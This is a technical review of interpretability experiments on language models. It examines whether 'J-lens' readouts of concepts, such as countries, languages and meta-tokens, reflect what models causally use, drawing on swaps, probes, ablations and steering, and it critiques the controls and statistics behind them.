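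A rhyming couplet gives weaker evidence. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. But "morning" and "light" often occur together, so their vectors may overlap too.

On Opus 4.5, the readouts for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" also follow the expected order. The value 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 about eight layers later on the 0-to-100 scale, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the same depths matter for the result.

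### Building the concept without the J-lens

All these swaps used J-lens vectors, which by construction tend to make the model say a word. A concept might have another representation that matters just as much and that the J-lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts:

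p_c = E[h | c] − E[h]

Next they split the probe p_c into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was the best approximation of p_c by a nonnegative combination of 25 J-lens vectors, and accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance. They repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the swap exchanged | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
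| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The small J-space part worked as well as the original swap and more than twice as well as the much larger remainder. In the last row, clamping means holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unedited run. Clamping removed most of the remainder's effect, which suggests that the remainder had worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

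However, the clamp slightly biases the test against the remainder. If the swap replaced China with France, the clamp kept China in the J-space throughout, so the remainder had to change the answer while the J-space still favored the old one. The drop to 6% shows that the J-space part has more influence on the answer when the two conflict. It doesn't show that the remainder would have no effect if the J-space contained no country.

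A simpler experiment used edits of equal size. The model had to think of an item in a category and name it, and a swap succeeded if the replacement reached the model's top five. Swapping the J-space part of a concept vector succeeded in 59% of trials, swapping the remainder in 5%, and swapping the J-lens vectors themselves in 88%. So the J-space part's advantage over the remainder doesn't depend on a larger edit, at least when the task is just to name something.

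### A different result on Qwen

Nanda's group repeated the two-hop test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote new questions that the model could answer and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. Swapping the answer itself turned out to "strictly dominate" swapping the intermediate concept, which had seemed weak but effective before the comparison. On some individual prompts, the two swaps were about equally effective.

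Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. Many involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors differ by roughly a fixed "capital of" direction. In effect, he accepts the Frenchness explanation or something like it for these questions on this model. He may be right, but he proposed this after seeing the result, and it needs testing on harder questions whose answers have no such relation to the intermediate concept.

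Even if a model really does look up the capital of whichever country it finds, inserting "Beijing" just before the output should raise the probability of "Beijing" more than inserting "China" earlier. A stronger effect from the answer swap therefore doesn't settle whether the model uses the intermediate concept. It is more informative to check whether the intermediate swap works at any layers where the answer swap doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues found such layers in Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda reports none in Qwen, so the two-hop results for Qwen don't rule out that the intermediate vector merely carries some of the answer.

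J-lens edits may also be weaker on this model in general. Nanda's group found a weak but positive effect when the model had to name an item from a category. Their poetry and arithmetic replications failed, which he thinks could be due to experimenter error or the model's lesser abilities. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested a different intervention on the same model, injecting a concept along its J-lens vector and asking the model what it was thinking of. The concept's rank in the answer improved substantially but remained two orders of magnitude short of the range in which the model would report it. The concept did reach that range in Ouro-2.6B, which has about a tenth of the parameters, so model size alone doesn't determine how well these vectors work.

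### One swap for many questions

If later layers read a country from the J-space and use it to complete different kinds of prompts, the same J-space edit should change many different answers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the J-space on prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

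The systematic version covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four concepts, which form 12 ordered pairs of source and target, so the 16 questions gave 192 trials. The swap made the predicted answer rank first in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

The figure of 40% describes none of the categories well:

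| Category | Successes at normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 (35%) |
| Number words | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| All | 76 of 192 (40%) |

Month swaps sometimes succeeded, but animal swaps rarely did. The successful swap of spider for ant therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of animal swaps, although the model had to infer the animal in that prompt, whereas the other animal prompts named it.

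When a swap failed, the top answer was usually still the correct one for the original concept, and the predicted answer often appeared lower in the list. This suggests many edits pushed in the right direction but were too weak, which fits the improvement at double strength.

The country results show that later layers combine the edit with the question, because a vector that simply promoted "Beijing" would also promote it on the language question. But the results don't distinguish a lookup from Nanda's additive explanation, since adding Chineseness to "language" would also give the right answer. The layer test is better evidence about which explanation is correct.

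### Germany as a control

A France-to-China swap may also affect concepts other than France. The vectors for European countries probably overlap, so the edit may move anything European towards China. To check this, a researcher can apply the same edit to a prompt about a third country. For example, the model should still answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany.

An invented example shows how the control can fail. Suppose the vectors for France, Germany and China each have length 1. France and Germany have an inner product of 0.6, and China has an inner product of 0.3 with each. The activation on the Germany prompt is 10 times the Germany vector, with no separate France component. Because the vectors overlap, the swap still computes 5.6 units of France and 1.3 of China, and exchanges these two amounts.

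| Strength of the France-to-China swap | Score of "Germany" | Score of "China" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Normal | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Double | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Germany stays ahead at normal strength, but China overtakes it at double strength, even though the edit was meant to affect only France. So when a stronger swap produces more successes, as in the rise from 76 to 101, the edit may also be less specific.

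*JLence* ran this control on three open models, and it held only on Qwen2.5-7B. There, the France-to-China edit worked on France, while the probability of "Beijing" on the Germany prompt stayed at about 0.005. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit cut the probability of "Berlin" on the Germany prompt from 0.48 to 0.008. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B gave the clearest result on France, with the edit changing the model's answers for capital, language, continent and currency to China's. But the edit also changed its answer for Germany's capital, with "Beijing" reaching a probability of 0.72 on the Germany prompt, compared with 0.42 on the France prompt.

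The Gemma edit is still causal evidence, since it shows that the model uses the component when it answers questions about countries. But the component represents something broader than France, perhaps European countries in general, and the claim has to reflect that. These results come from one person's code and a handful of prompts. They also can't show how the control depends on model size, because the models come from different families and the 9B one is instruction-tuned.

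### Does a strong readout mark a good candidate?

It would be useful to know in advance which swaps will work. One guide is how active the source concept was before the edit, since most of Gurnee and colleagues' failed swaps began with a weak one. They measured this with workspace loading, the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's J-lens vector:

loading = average of (h·v_s) / (‖h‖ ‖v_s‖)

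The average covers the position of the concept's name and the position where the model answers. Loading predicted the effect of the swap well. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

Part of the link between loading and swap success is built into the method, because a strongly loaded concept usually gets a bigger edit. A researcher could test whether loading also indicates which concepts the model uses by rescaling all the edits to the same size and checking whether loading still predicts success.

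For the same reason, a failed swap on a weakly loaded concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that concept. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small integers outside the workspace, or its representation of them may not align with the vectors for those words. In the second case, the model could depend heavily on a representation of "seven" that the J-lens barely detects.

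The relationship between loading and success is also hard to interpret because it pools four categories that differ in both. If countries load strongly and swap well for one reason, and number words load weakly and swap badly for another, the two measures will correlate across all trials even if loading doesn't help predict whether France or Japan will swap better.

The relationship can even reverse, as in these invented results:

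| Category | Strong readout | Weak readout |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Number words | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Both | 33 of 50 (66%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Overall, swaps succeed about twice as often when the readout is strong, but within each category they succeed more often when it is weak. This kind of reversal when data are split into groups is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because countries, which have a high success rate, make up 80% of the strong readouts, while number words make up 80% of the weak ones.

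Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. The overall figures support choosing the concept with the stronger readout when the options are a country and a number, because that concept is probably the country. They don't help with choosing between two countries, and in this example they would lead to the wrong choice. Gurnee and colleagues' published results don't show whether loading predicts success within a category, so for now loading is better evidence for choosing among categories than among concepts within one.

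A study of function vectors shows the same problem in real data. A function vector is the difference between a model's average activation after correct examples of a task and after incorrect ones. Adding it to the activations can make the model perform the task, such as giving antonyms, without any examples. An early study of three tasks found a correlation of −0.572 between how similar two vectors were and how well one worked on the other's prompts. The correlation vanished within each task. The vectors had almost never worked on two of the three tasks, and the differences between tasks had produced the overall correlation.

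Nadaf (2026) repeated the analysis with 12 tasks on six models in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. The overall correlations ranged from −0.199 to +0.126. The task a pair of vectors came from explained 40–59% of the variance in success, and similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points. One model, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, showed a true reversal, with a correlation of −0.187 overall and an average of +0.139 within tasks.

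These correlations involve the similarity between two steering vectors, so they don't test workspace loading, but the same analysis would suit the 192 swaps. A researcher would first predict a swap's success from its category alone, then add loading and see how much the prediction improves.

Nadaf also reports that steering can work where a readout finds nothing. On country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, function vectors reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens put the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of examples. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which makes it weaker evidence for keeping concepts with weak readouts. The steering score accepted an answer anywhere in a short completion, while the lens score required the correct next token. The lens was also reading the unsteered model, and the 5.6% came at layer 32, the last one, where the logit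 lens should simply show the model's own next-token prediction.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scores concept detection and steering separately, and gives firmer evidence that a good readout doesn't guarantee a good intervention. It tests methods for finding a concept's direction in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts at each of four combinations of model and layer. The detection score is the AUC for telling text that contains the concept from text that doesn't. For steering, a language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

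| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

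The first two methods detect concepts almost equally well, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well as the probe. The two sparse autoencoder rows most closely match the problem of choosing candidates from readouts. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

The benchmark didn't include the J-lens, whose vectors come from causal effects, so its readouts may match the effects of its interventions more closely than a probe's do. The steering task was also harder than a swap in one respect, because the model had to write a fluent response of up to 128 tokens that contained the concept and still followed an unrelated instruction. A two-hop swap only has to change the next token, but the new token must be the one answer that follows from the new concept.

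## A language name that is readable but not always used

The probes in AXBENCH detected concepts well but steered poorly, perhaps because a probe's direction isn't the one the model uses. A J-lens vector can show a similar gap on some tasks even though swaps along it work on others. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the readout on all four kinds of task tested. Swapping it for "French" changes the model's answer on two of them but has almost no effect on the other two.

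### One passage, four tasks

The experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues took eight short prose passages that never name their own language. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language, at the tokens of the question. One Spanish passage gave these results:

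| Task | Normal answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language switches (the passage contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

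Across the eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap on essentially every trial when the task was to name the language or reason from it. Its continuations and its detection of the intruding sentence hardly changed. Yet the language's name appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four kinds of task.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a word's presence in a readout doesn't establish that the model uses it. The failed swaps on number words were ambiguous because those words had weak readouts. Here the passage, the readable word and the edit stay the same, and only the task changes. "Spanish" is readable both when the model continues the passage and when it names the language, so the readout gives equal reason to think the model uses the word in both tasks. The swap supports that conclusion only for naming the language.

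On its own, the unchanged continuation would show very little, because the swap might have targeted the wrong layers, the vector might have captured too little of the concept, or the code might have contained a bug. These explanations are unlikely, since the same swap changed the answer from "Spanish" to "French" on the naming task. And because the continuation stayed in Spanish, the swap probably didn't succeed on the naming task just by pushing all output towards French.

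Eight passages are also too few to establish a null result by themselves. Even if none of the eight continuations had changed, the true rate of change could be as high as 31% (a one-sided 95% limit). The evidence for a difference between tasks is stronger. If the swap changed all eight answers on one task and none on another, a split that complete in favour of the first task would occur by chance only once in 256 times.

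The tasks may still differ in how large an edit they need. Suppose the swap lowers the log-probability of Spanish relative to French by 5 nats on every task. If Spanish leads by 3 nats when the model names the language and by 12 when it continues several lines of Spanish prose, the swap changes only the first output, although it affects both tasks. Measuring the probabilities of Spanish and French next words would reveal an effect too small to change the output.

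The swap also covered only the question's tokens. It left the passage unchanged, so the model can still attend to the Spanish words there to continue it. The result therefore shows only that continuation doesn't depend on "Spanish" at the question's tokens. Extending that claim to the passage would require a swap over the whole prompt.

The intruding sentence is weaker evidence than the continuation because it isn't clear which answer the swap should produce. If the model relied on the language's name, a passage relabelled as French would match the French sentence, so the answer should become "no". But the rest of the passage is still in Spanish and would now clash with the label, so "yes" would also be sensible.

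### A count that guides the line break

The converse also happens. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eleven passages broken into lines of roughly equal width. To continue in the same format, the model has to start a new line at about the right column. The researchers looked for two-digit numbers and number words among the top three tokens of the readouts, and used a swap that replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. On one passage they found:

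| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | New line at about the right column | Same |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages showed the same pattern. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, but numbers were almost absent from the readouts when it only had to continue the text. They appeared most often when it needed the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that task.

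If a readout doesn't show some information, the model may still have it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, point to earlier work showing that language models keep count of the characters in a line. The model could hold this count in a form that doesn't resemble any number word.

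The swap didn't move the line break, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The readout showed hardly any numbers to exchange, so the edit was probably tiny. A better test would find a direction for line length without the lens, for example by comparing average activations at different lengths, and then change the activation along it.

The results for grammar were similar. When the researchers prompted the model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it produced "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. When they prompted it for the next word's part of speech instead, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Tense, British spelling, tone and other properties of text showed a similar pattern. The model's next words always fit the property, whether or not its name was readable.

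The researchers also measured some of these properties with probes from which they had removed the J-space part. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Conversely, telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the readout but left the Python probe near its baseline. "Python" in a readout may therefore reflect what the model has been told to imagine rather than the actual code.

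### Needed to avoid a word, but not to say it

Whether the model needs a readable concept can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either that country or one the sentence does not describe. They kept the 63 items on which the model could do both reliably, then ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector.

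In the late workspace layers (75 to 92), the ablation made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction. In the early workspace layers (38 to 54), it had almost no effect on naming, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. An experimenter who tested only naming would have concluded that the model did not use the early component.

The selection of items could have inflated this result. The researchers kept only items on which the model almost always avoided the word, so almost any disturbance might make it use the word more often. As a control, they applied an edit of the same size to a different concept from the same category, and it had a significantly smaller effect.

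### Removing the ten most active words

Each of these experiments edited a particular concept. To test how much the model depends on readable concepts in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed many at once and measured task accuracy. They ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, over a range of layers. They spared any word among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt internal reasoning without simply preventing the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

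Two-hop questions were a positive control, since swaps had already shown that the model uses J-lens vectors to answer them. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on these questions from nearly perfect to near zero. On text resembling the training data, the ablation disturbed the next-token prediction much less at most positions. The predictions that changed often depended on something the context only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases the ablated model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic.

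The researchers then tried fourteen tasks, and used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without ablation as a reference:

| Tasks | What the model must produce | Sonnet 4.5 after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), sentiment, CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English), odd one out | A choice or a label | At or near its normal score, even under heavy ablation |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | Words from the passage | At or near its normal score, even under heavy ablation |
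| Two-hop questions, TriviaQA (general knowledge), analogies | An answer the prompt doesn't supply | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets | Text of its own | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) with written working | The steps, then a number | Substantially more robust than without working |
| GSM8K without working | A number | Much less robust than with working |

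### General damage

With ten directions removed at every position, Sonnet kept its normal scores on five tasks and fell well below Haiku on seven. This pattern doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea that the removal just damages the model, so that more demanding tasks fail first. A generally weakened Sonnet should resemble a smaller model and do somewhat worse on most tasks. Lucky guesses can't explain the difference between the two groups of tasks either, because a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, far below Sonnet's normal score.

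The GSM8K results also count against the idea that small errors build up over a long output, since writing out the working should then have made the model more fragile. Gurnee and colleagues think written working helps because the model can write down intermediate results instead of holding them in the J-space. But it also divides a problem into easier steps, which general damage would disrupt less too.

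A control edit can separate the explanations more directly. For the medium range of layers, the researchers included a control that removes random directions, but this edit is much smaller than the ablation unless it is scaled up. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 0.2% of an activation's squared length, whereas the ablation targets the most active J-lens vectors. A model could therefore work normally under the random control even if any edit as large as the ablation would disrupt it.

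Gurnee and colleagues used stronger controls in a related experiment, in which models described their stream of consciousness. Ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors in layers 38 to 54 sharply reduced the share of responses with language about experience in Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models. Control edits of the same size, at the same layers and positions, left that share near normal. Some of these controls weakened the activation along directions taken from the model's own activations on unrelated text, which is a stronger test than random directions. The ablation only slightly lowered the quality of stories the models wrote.

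That makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the change in how the models described experience, but it doesn't rule it out for the fourteen tasks. In the same experiment, removing more vectors or ablating later layers tended to cause general damage that made the responses incoherent, and Haiku 4.5 lost coherence before its descriptions changed in any other way. The fourteen tasks need their own size-matched controls at each of the three strengths.

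Even with those controls, two-hop questions might simply be more fragile than sentiment labels. The strongest evidence against this would be an equally large edit outside the J-space that impairs sentiment classification but leaves two-hop questions intact. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation.

A task's survival under ablation is also ambiguous. The ablation removes ten vectors, but about 25 are typically active in the workspace layers, so the model may rely on some of those that remain. The ablation also spares likely next tokens. In sentiment classification, these probably include both "positive" and "negative", so the most relevant words stay in place when the model answers. Sparing these tokens can't fully explain why sentiment classification survives, because the answer to a trivia question is usually a likely next token too, and performance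 on TriviaQA fell sharply.

The model may also reason partly with concepts that the J-lens can't name. In the same set of responses, Patrick Butlin and colleagues argue that the J-space may only approximate the representations that matter. If so, the model could still perform a task after the ablation because the ablation missed the concepts the task depends on.

### What "automatic" means

Gurnee and colleagues call processing "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the J-space, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They acknowledge the analogy is only partial, and suggest one could define automatic processing in a language model as whatever doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, "automatic tasks survive ablation" is true whatever the results are. It becomes an empirical claim only if someone can identify the automatic tasks before the ablation, which the researchers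 say they can't yet do for an arbitrary task.

Factual recall shows the problem. The researchers give one-step recall as an example of automatic processing, and performance on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, survived the ablation. TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge, yet the ablation lowered its score to well below Haiku's. Calling TriviaQA deliberate after seeing this result would not explain the drop.

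A more obvious difference is that MMLU supplies the possible answers. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model has to choose, label or copy, while in the seven where it fell most, the model has to produce an answer or text of its own. The effect might therefore depend on whether the model has to recognise an answer or produce one. Researchers could test this by adding four options to the TriviaQA questions and removing the options from MMLU. But this explanation doesn't fit every result either, because the model also produces new text when it continues a passage, and neither the language swap nor the ablation had much effect on that.

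A better criterion would be independent of the lens. Dehaene and colleagues suggest adapting a test of conscious processing in people and other animals. Learning to link two stimuli that overlap in time can happen without awareness, but linking them across a gap of a second or two seems to require it. In the version for language models, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, J-space ablation impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

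With this test, we predict in advance which cases the ablation should impair, and the model has to produce the same kind of answer in every case. But a longer gap probably makes the task harder, so general damage to the model could produce the same pattern. The ablation would therefore have to impair the long-gap cases more than an equally large control edit does.

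## Tokens that appear on ambiguous sentences: a preliminary causal claim

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which concept to look for, such as a country or the language of a passage. But while replicating Anthropic's work on Qwen 3.6 27B, Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Nanda unexpectedly found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the J-lens readouts for lines of verse. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, they describe how they followed this up with a causal test, and which versions of the test failed.

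### Where the tokens appear

One of the first prompts was "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. The words could be ordinary prose, but the line break suggests a song or a poem. At the line break, the J-lens showed the Chinese tokens, and shortly afterwards it showed "song" or "poem".

The group calls them interpretative meta-tokens because they seem to describe processing the model is about to do. The four are 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). Each is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary, so the J-lens has a vector for it. The group suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies contain something similar, which the J-lens can't label because the English phrases take several tokens.

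The same tokens appeared on quotations, crossword clues, tweets, puns and a string of gibberish, but were much rarer in Wikipedia articles. They were fairly common in ordinary chat, perhaps because chat contains many ambiguous sentences, but the researchers had not yet checked this. When they put "A poem:" before the verse, the tokens largely disappeared and words for the genre appeared instead.

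The prefix is a better control than Wikipedia because the verse stays the same. Wikipedia articles differ from crossword clues in length, style and layout as well as clarity. Position also matters, since the tokens appear more often at punctuation and line breaks even in Wikipedia. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* holds the words fixed in another way, by placing the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation. Its lens ranks "humour or irony" much higher in the sarcastic one. A researcher could similarly place an ambiguous sentence in one conversation that settles its meaning and another that doesn't.

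A related token also appeared on an unambiguous question. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a variant of the J-lens that calculates the derivatives differently, so that fewer errors build up between layers. On "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", this lens showed 是什么呢 ("what is this?") as early as layer 6. The token and lens are both different, but the result raises the possibility that such tokens appear whenever the model has something to work out.

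### Steering away from the tokens

To test whether the tokens matter, the group subtracted multiples of their J-lens vectors from the activations, which is called negative steering. They wrote two prompts for each of three kinds of context. These are examples of the replies:

| Context | Prompt | Without steering | With negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." | Explains the double meaning of "beat" | Lists the health benefits of eggs |
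| Rhyme | Three lines of verse, the last ending in "stays" | Continues with a line ending in "days" | Continues without rhyme |
| Wordplay hint | "Cats are my favorite animal (wordplay)." | Replies with cat puns | Makes plain remarks about cats as pets |

The researchers steered at the punctuation and at the chat-format markers after it. They steered at every position for the rhymes, which had no chat format. Using all the workspace layers or only those where the tokens were prominent made no difference. They sampled 50 replies to each prompt, and a language model judged whether each reply showed recognition of the context. Only coherent replies on the right topic counted.

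Negative steering lowered the recognition rate. In later tests, the drop was consistent, and steering with random vectors had little or no effect.

### Tuning the strength

For each prompt and each vector, including the random ones, the group increased the steering strength to the largest value at which the model remained coherent. This partly makes up for the weakness of random vectors, which later layers may ignore, by letting the random edits grow until they were about to disrupt the model.

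But coherence is a crude measure of damage. A model can still write fluent paragraphs about eggs after losing some general ability to notice jokes. Steering at the largest tolerable strength may also give the vectors a much larger effect than they normally have. Plotting recognition against steering strength would help. If recognition falls at much lower strengths than coherence does, general damage is a less likely explanation.

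A stricter control would use J-lens vectors for unrelated Chinese tokens that are equally active at the same positions.

Counting only coherent replies can also create a drop. Suppose the model catches the pun in 40 of 50 replies, and steering turns 20 of those 40 into nonsense but leaves the other ten unchanged. Recognition among coherent replies falls from 80% to 67%, although steering hasn't made the model take any pun literally. Choosing a steering strength at which nearly all replies remain coherent keeps this effect small.

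### What the judge measures

Another problem with the pun test is that the edit might make the model less likely to explain meanings, even if it still recognises the pun. The group steered away from tokens for "what does it mean", and the unsteered reply about eggs explains what a word means. Nanda raises a similar objection to some of Anthropic's experiments, where steering may only change whether the model says a particular word.

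This objection applies less to the other two contexts, because the model has to rhyme or make puns rather than explain anything. In the poem example, though, the steered model stopped rhyming but was probably still writing in the same genre, since its continuation reads like verse and includes the line "Like a flower that blooms, then fades away."

The group later addressed this problem in a test of 大概率 ("most likely"), a token that appears before the model hedges. The judge recorded whether the model committed to a single answer, not whether it used hedging words. Without steering, the model committed to a single answer in under 12% of replies on each of five prompts. Steering away from 大概率 raised this rate significantly, but random steering did not. For example, when asked where John went after running out of pencils, the steered model said he went to the stationery store, rather than listing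 several possibilities.

### Two interventions that failed

Steering at any single position did not work. The model may hold the information at several positions, so that editing one leaves the others intact. Alternatively, an edit at one position may be too small.

Ablation was also largely ineffective, which is more surprising because removing a component the model depends on should have some effect. The group's explanation is that the J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Suppose the model uses a unit vector u, the J-lens gives a unit vector d, and their inner product is c. Suppose also that the activation contains an amount a of u and nothing else along d. Ablating d then leaves a(1 − c²) of the component along u, so if c is 0.5, three-quarters of the concept remains. Removing all of it requires subtracting αd with α = a/c, which is 2a. That edit is four times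 as large as the ablation and moves the activation by about 1.7a in directions unrelated to the concept, which is more than the concept itself contributed.

Steering could have worked where ablation failed because the vector was imperfect, or because the model didn't need the component and steering, the larger edit, disrupted something else. Steering subtracts the same amount whether or not the token is active, so it can overshoot and leave the model in a state it never normally reaches.

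There is some evidence for the group's explanation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, on 30 two-hop questions, ablating the R-lens vectors for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens vectors in nearly all the models tested. J-lens vectors do seem to miss part of what models use, at least for concepts like these. The next step would be to ablate the R-lens vectors for the four meta-tokens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of fitted lenses, includes an R-lens for this model. It also includes a template lens with an entry for "what this means", which a researcher could use to check whether the result depends on the Chinese tokens.

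A later experiment by the group shows that a readout can identify the right concept even when its vector has no causal effect. When Qwen calculates a lowest common multiple, the J-lens shows "gcd", for greatest common divisor, but the J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect. The researchers then built directions for particular values of the divisor by averaging activations over prompts that shared each value. Replacing the direction for 9 with the one for 3 could change the answer for 27 and 90 from 270 to 810. Those are 27 × 90 divided by 9 and by 3 respectively, so the model appears to use the divisor in the calculation. The failed ablation of the meta-tokens likewise doesn't show that the concept behind them has no role in the model's computation.

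### Which choices bias the result

The group chose the six prompts because the meta-tokens were prominent on them, without considering whether steering worked. The result therefore covers only prompts with strong readouts, and the effect is probably smaller on a typical ambiguous sentence. The selection doesn't create a spurious causal effect, since the group compared steered and unsteered replies to the same prompt.

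The choice of intervention could be a more serious problem. If the researchers chose to steer at several positions because it worked on these six prompts after other edits had failed, the measured drop is probably too large. The random vectors partly guard against this because they received the same kind of edit. Repeating the test on held-out prompts would remove the problem.

The group also picked the examples in the table by hand to illustrate the effect, and says so. This doesn't bias the recognition rates, which come from all the eligible replies, but it can make the effect look larger than it is. Suppose the model recognizes a pun 80% of the time with or without steering. Among 50 replies of each kind, about 40 unsteered ones would recognize the pun and about 10 steered ones would miss it. Showing one of each would make a striking contrast even though steering had no effect. Replies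 drawn at random would give a fairer picture.

Fifty replies to one prompt are enough to estimate its recognition rate to within about 14 percentage points, but they provide little evidence about other prompts. For a claim about ambiguous sentences in general, the sample size is closer to six than to 300. If steering had no systematic effect, all six rates would still fall by chance one time in 64.

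Such tokens may also be uncommon. The group later ran an automated search over texts including encyclopedia articles, maths problems and chat, with 500 to 1,000 samples from each dataset. Most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the text, and only a few of the others passed further checks.

### Confusion, by-product or cause

Nanda leaves open whether the tokens indicate confusion, are a side effect of working out the context, or represent the model's intention to work it out. The gibberish example fits confusion best because there is no meaning to find, although the model may still try to find one. On the verse, the meta-tokens appeared before "poem", which is some evidence against a side effect.

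Further tests on the verse could separate these readings. A researcher could subtract the meta-token vectors in the layers before "poem" appears, then check whether "poem" still appears in later layers. They could also apply the same steering after adding "A poem:" to the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer the genre.

| Reading | Does "poem" still appear after steering? | Does steering still harm the rhyme after "A poem:"? | Do the tokens appear on text the model never works out? |
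|---|---|---|---|
| They mark confusion | Yes | Yes, because the harm has another cause | Yes |
| They follow from working out the context | Yes | Yes, for the same reason | No |
| They help the model work it out | Less often | Little or not at all | Yes, if the model tries |

The prefix test is the easiest to run and probably the most useful. If steering harms the rhyme just as much when the genre is stated, the original result probably came from damage to the model's ability to rhyme. For the first test, the researcher must check that the vectors for "poem" and the meta-tokens don't overlap. If they don't overlap and "poem" still disappears, adding the "poem" vector back should restore the rhyme.

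Even these tests might not separate confusion from an intention to resolve it, because a signal that the model is confused could trigger the processing that finds the genre. The first and third readings would then both be partly right.

### How the group words the claim

The first account says the tokens "seem somewhat causally meaningful" and calls the steering results "decent evidence of a causal role". It describes the results as preliminary, reports the failed interventions and warns that steering may simply be breaking the model. Nanda goes further and suggests, as his best guess, that the model ran a subroutine for resolving ambiguity.

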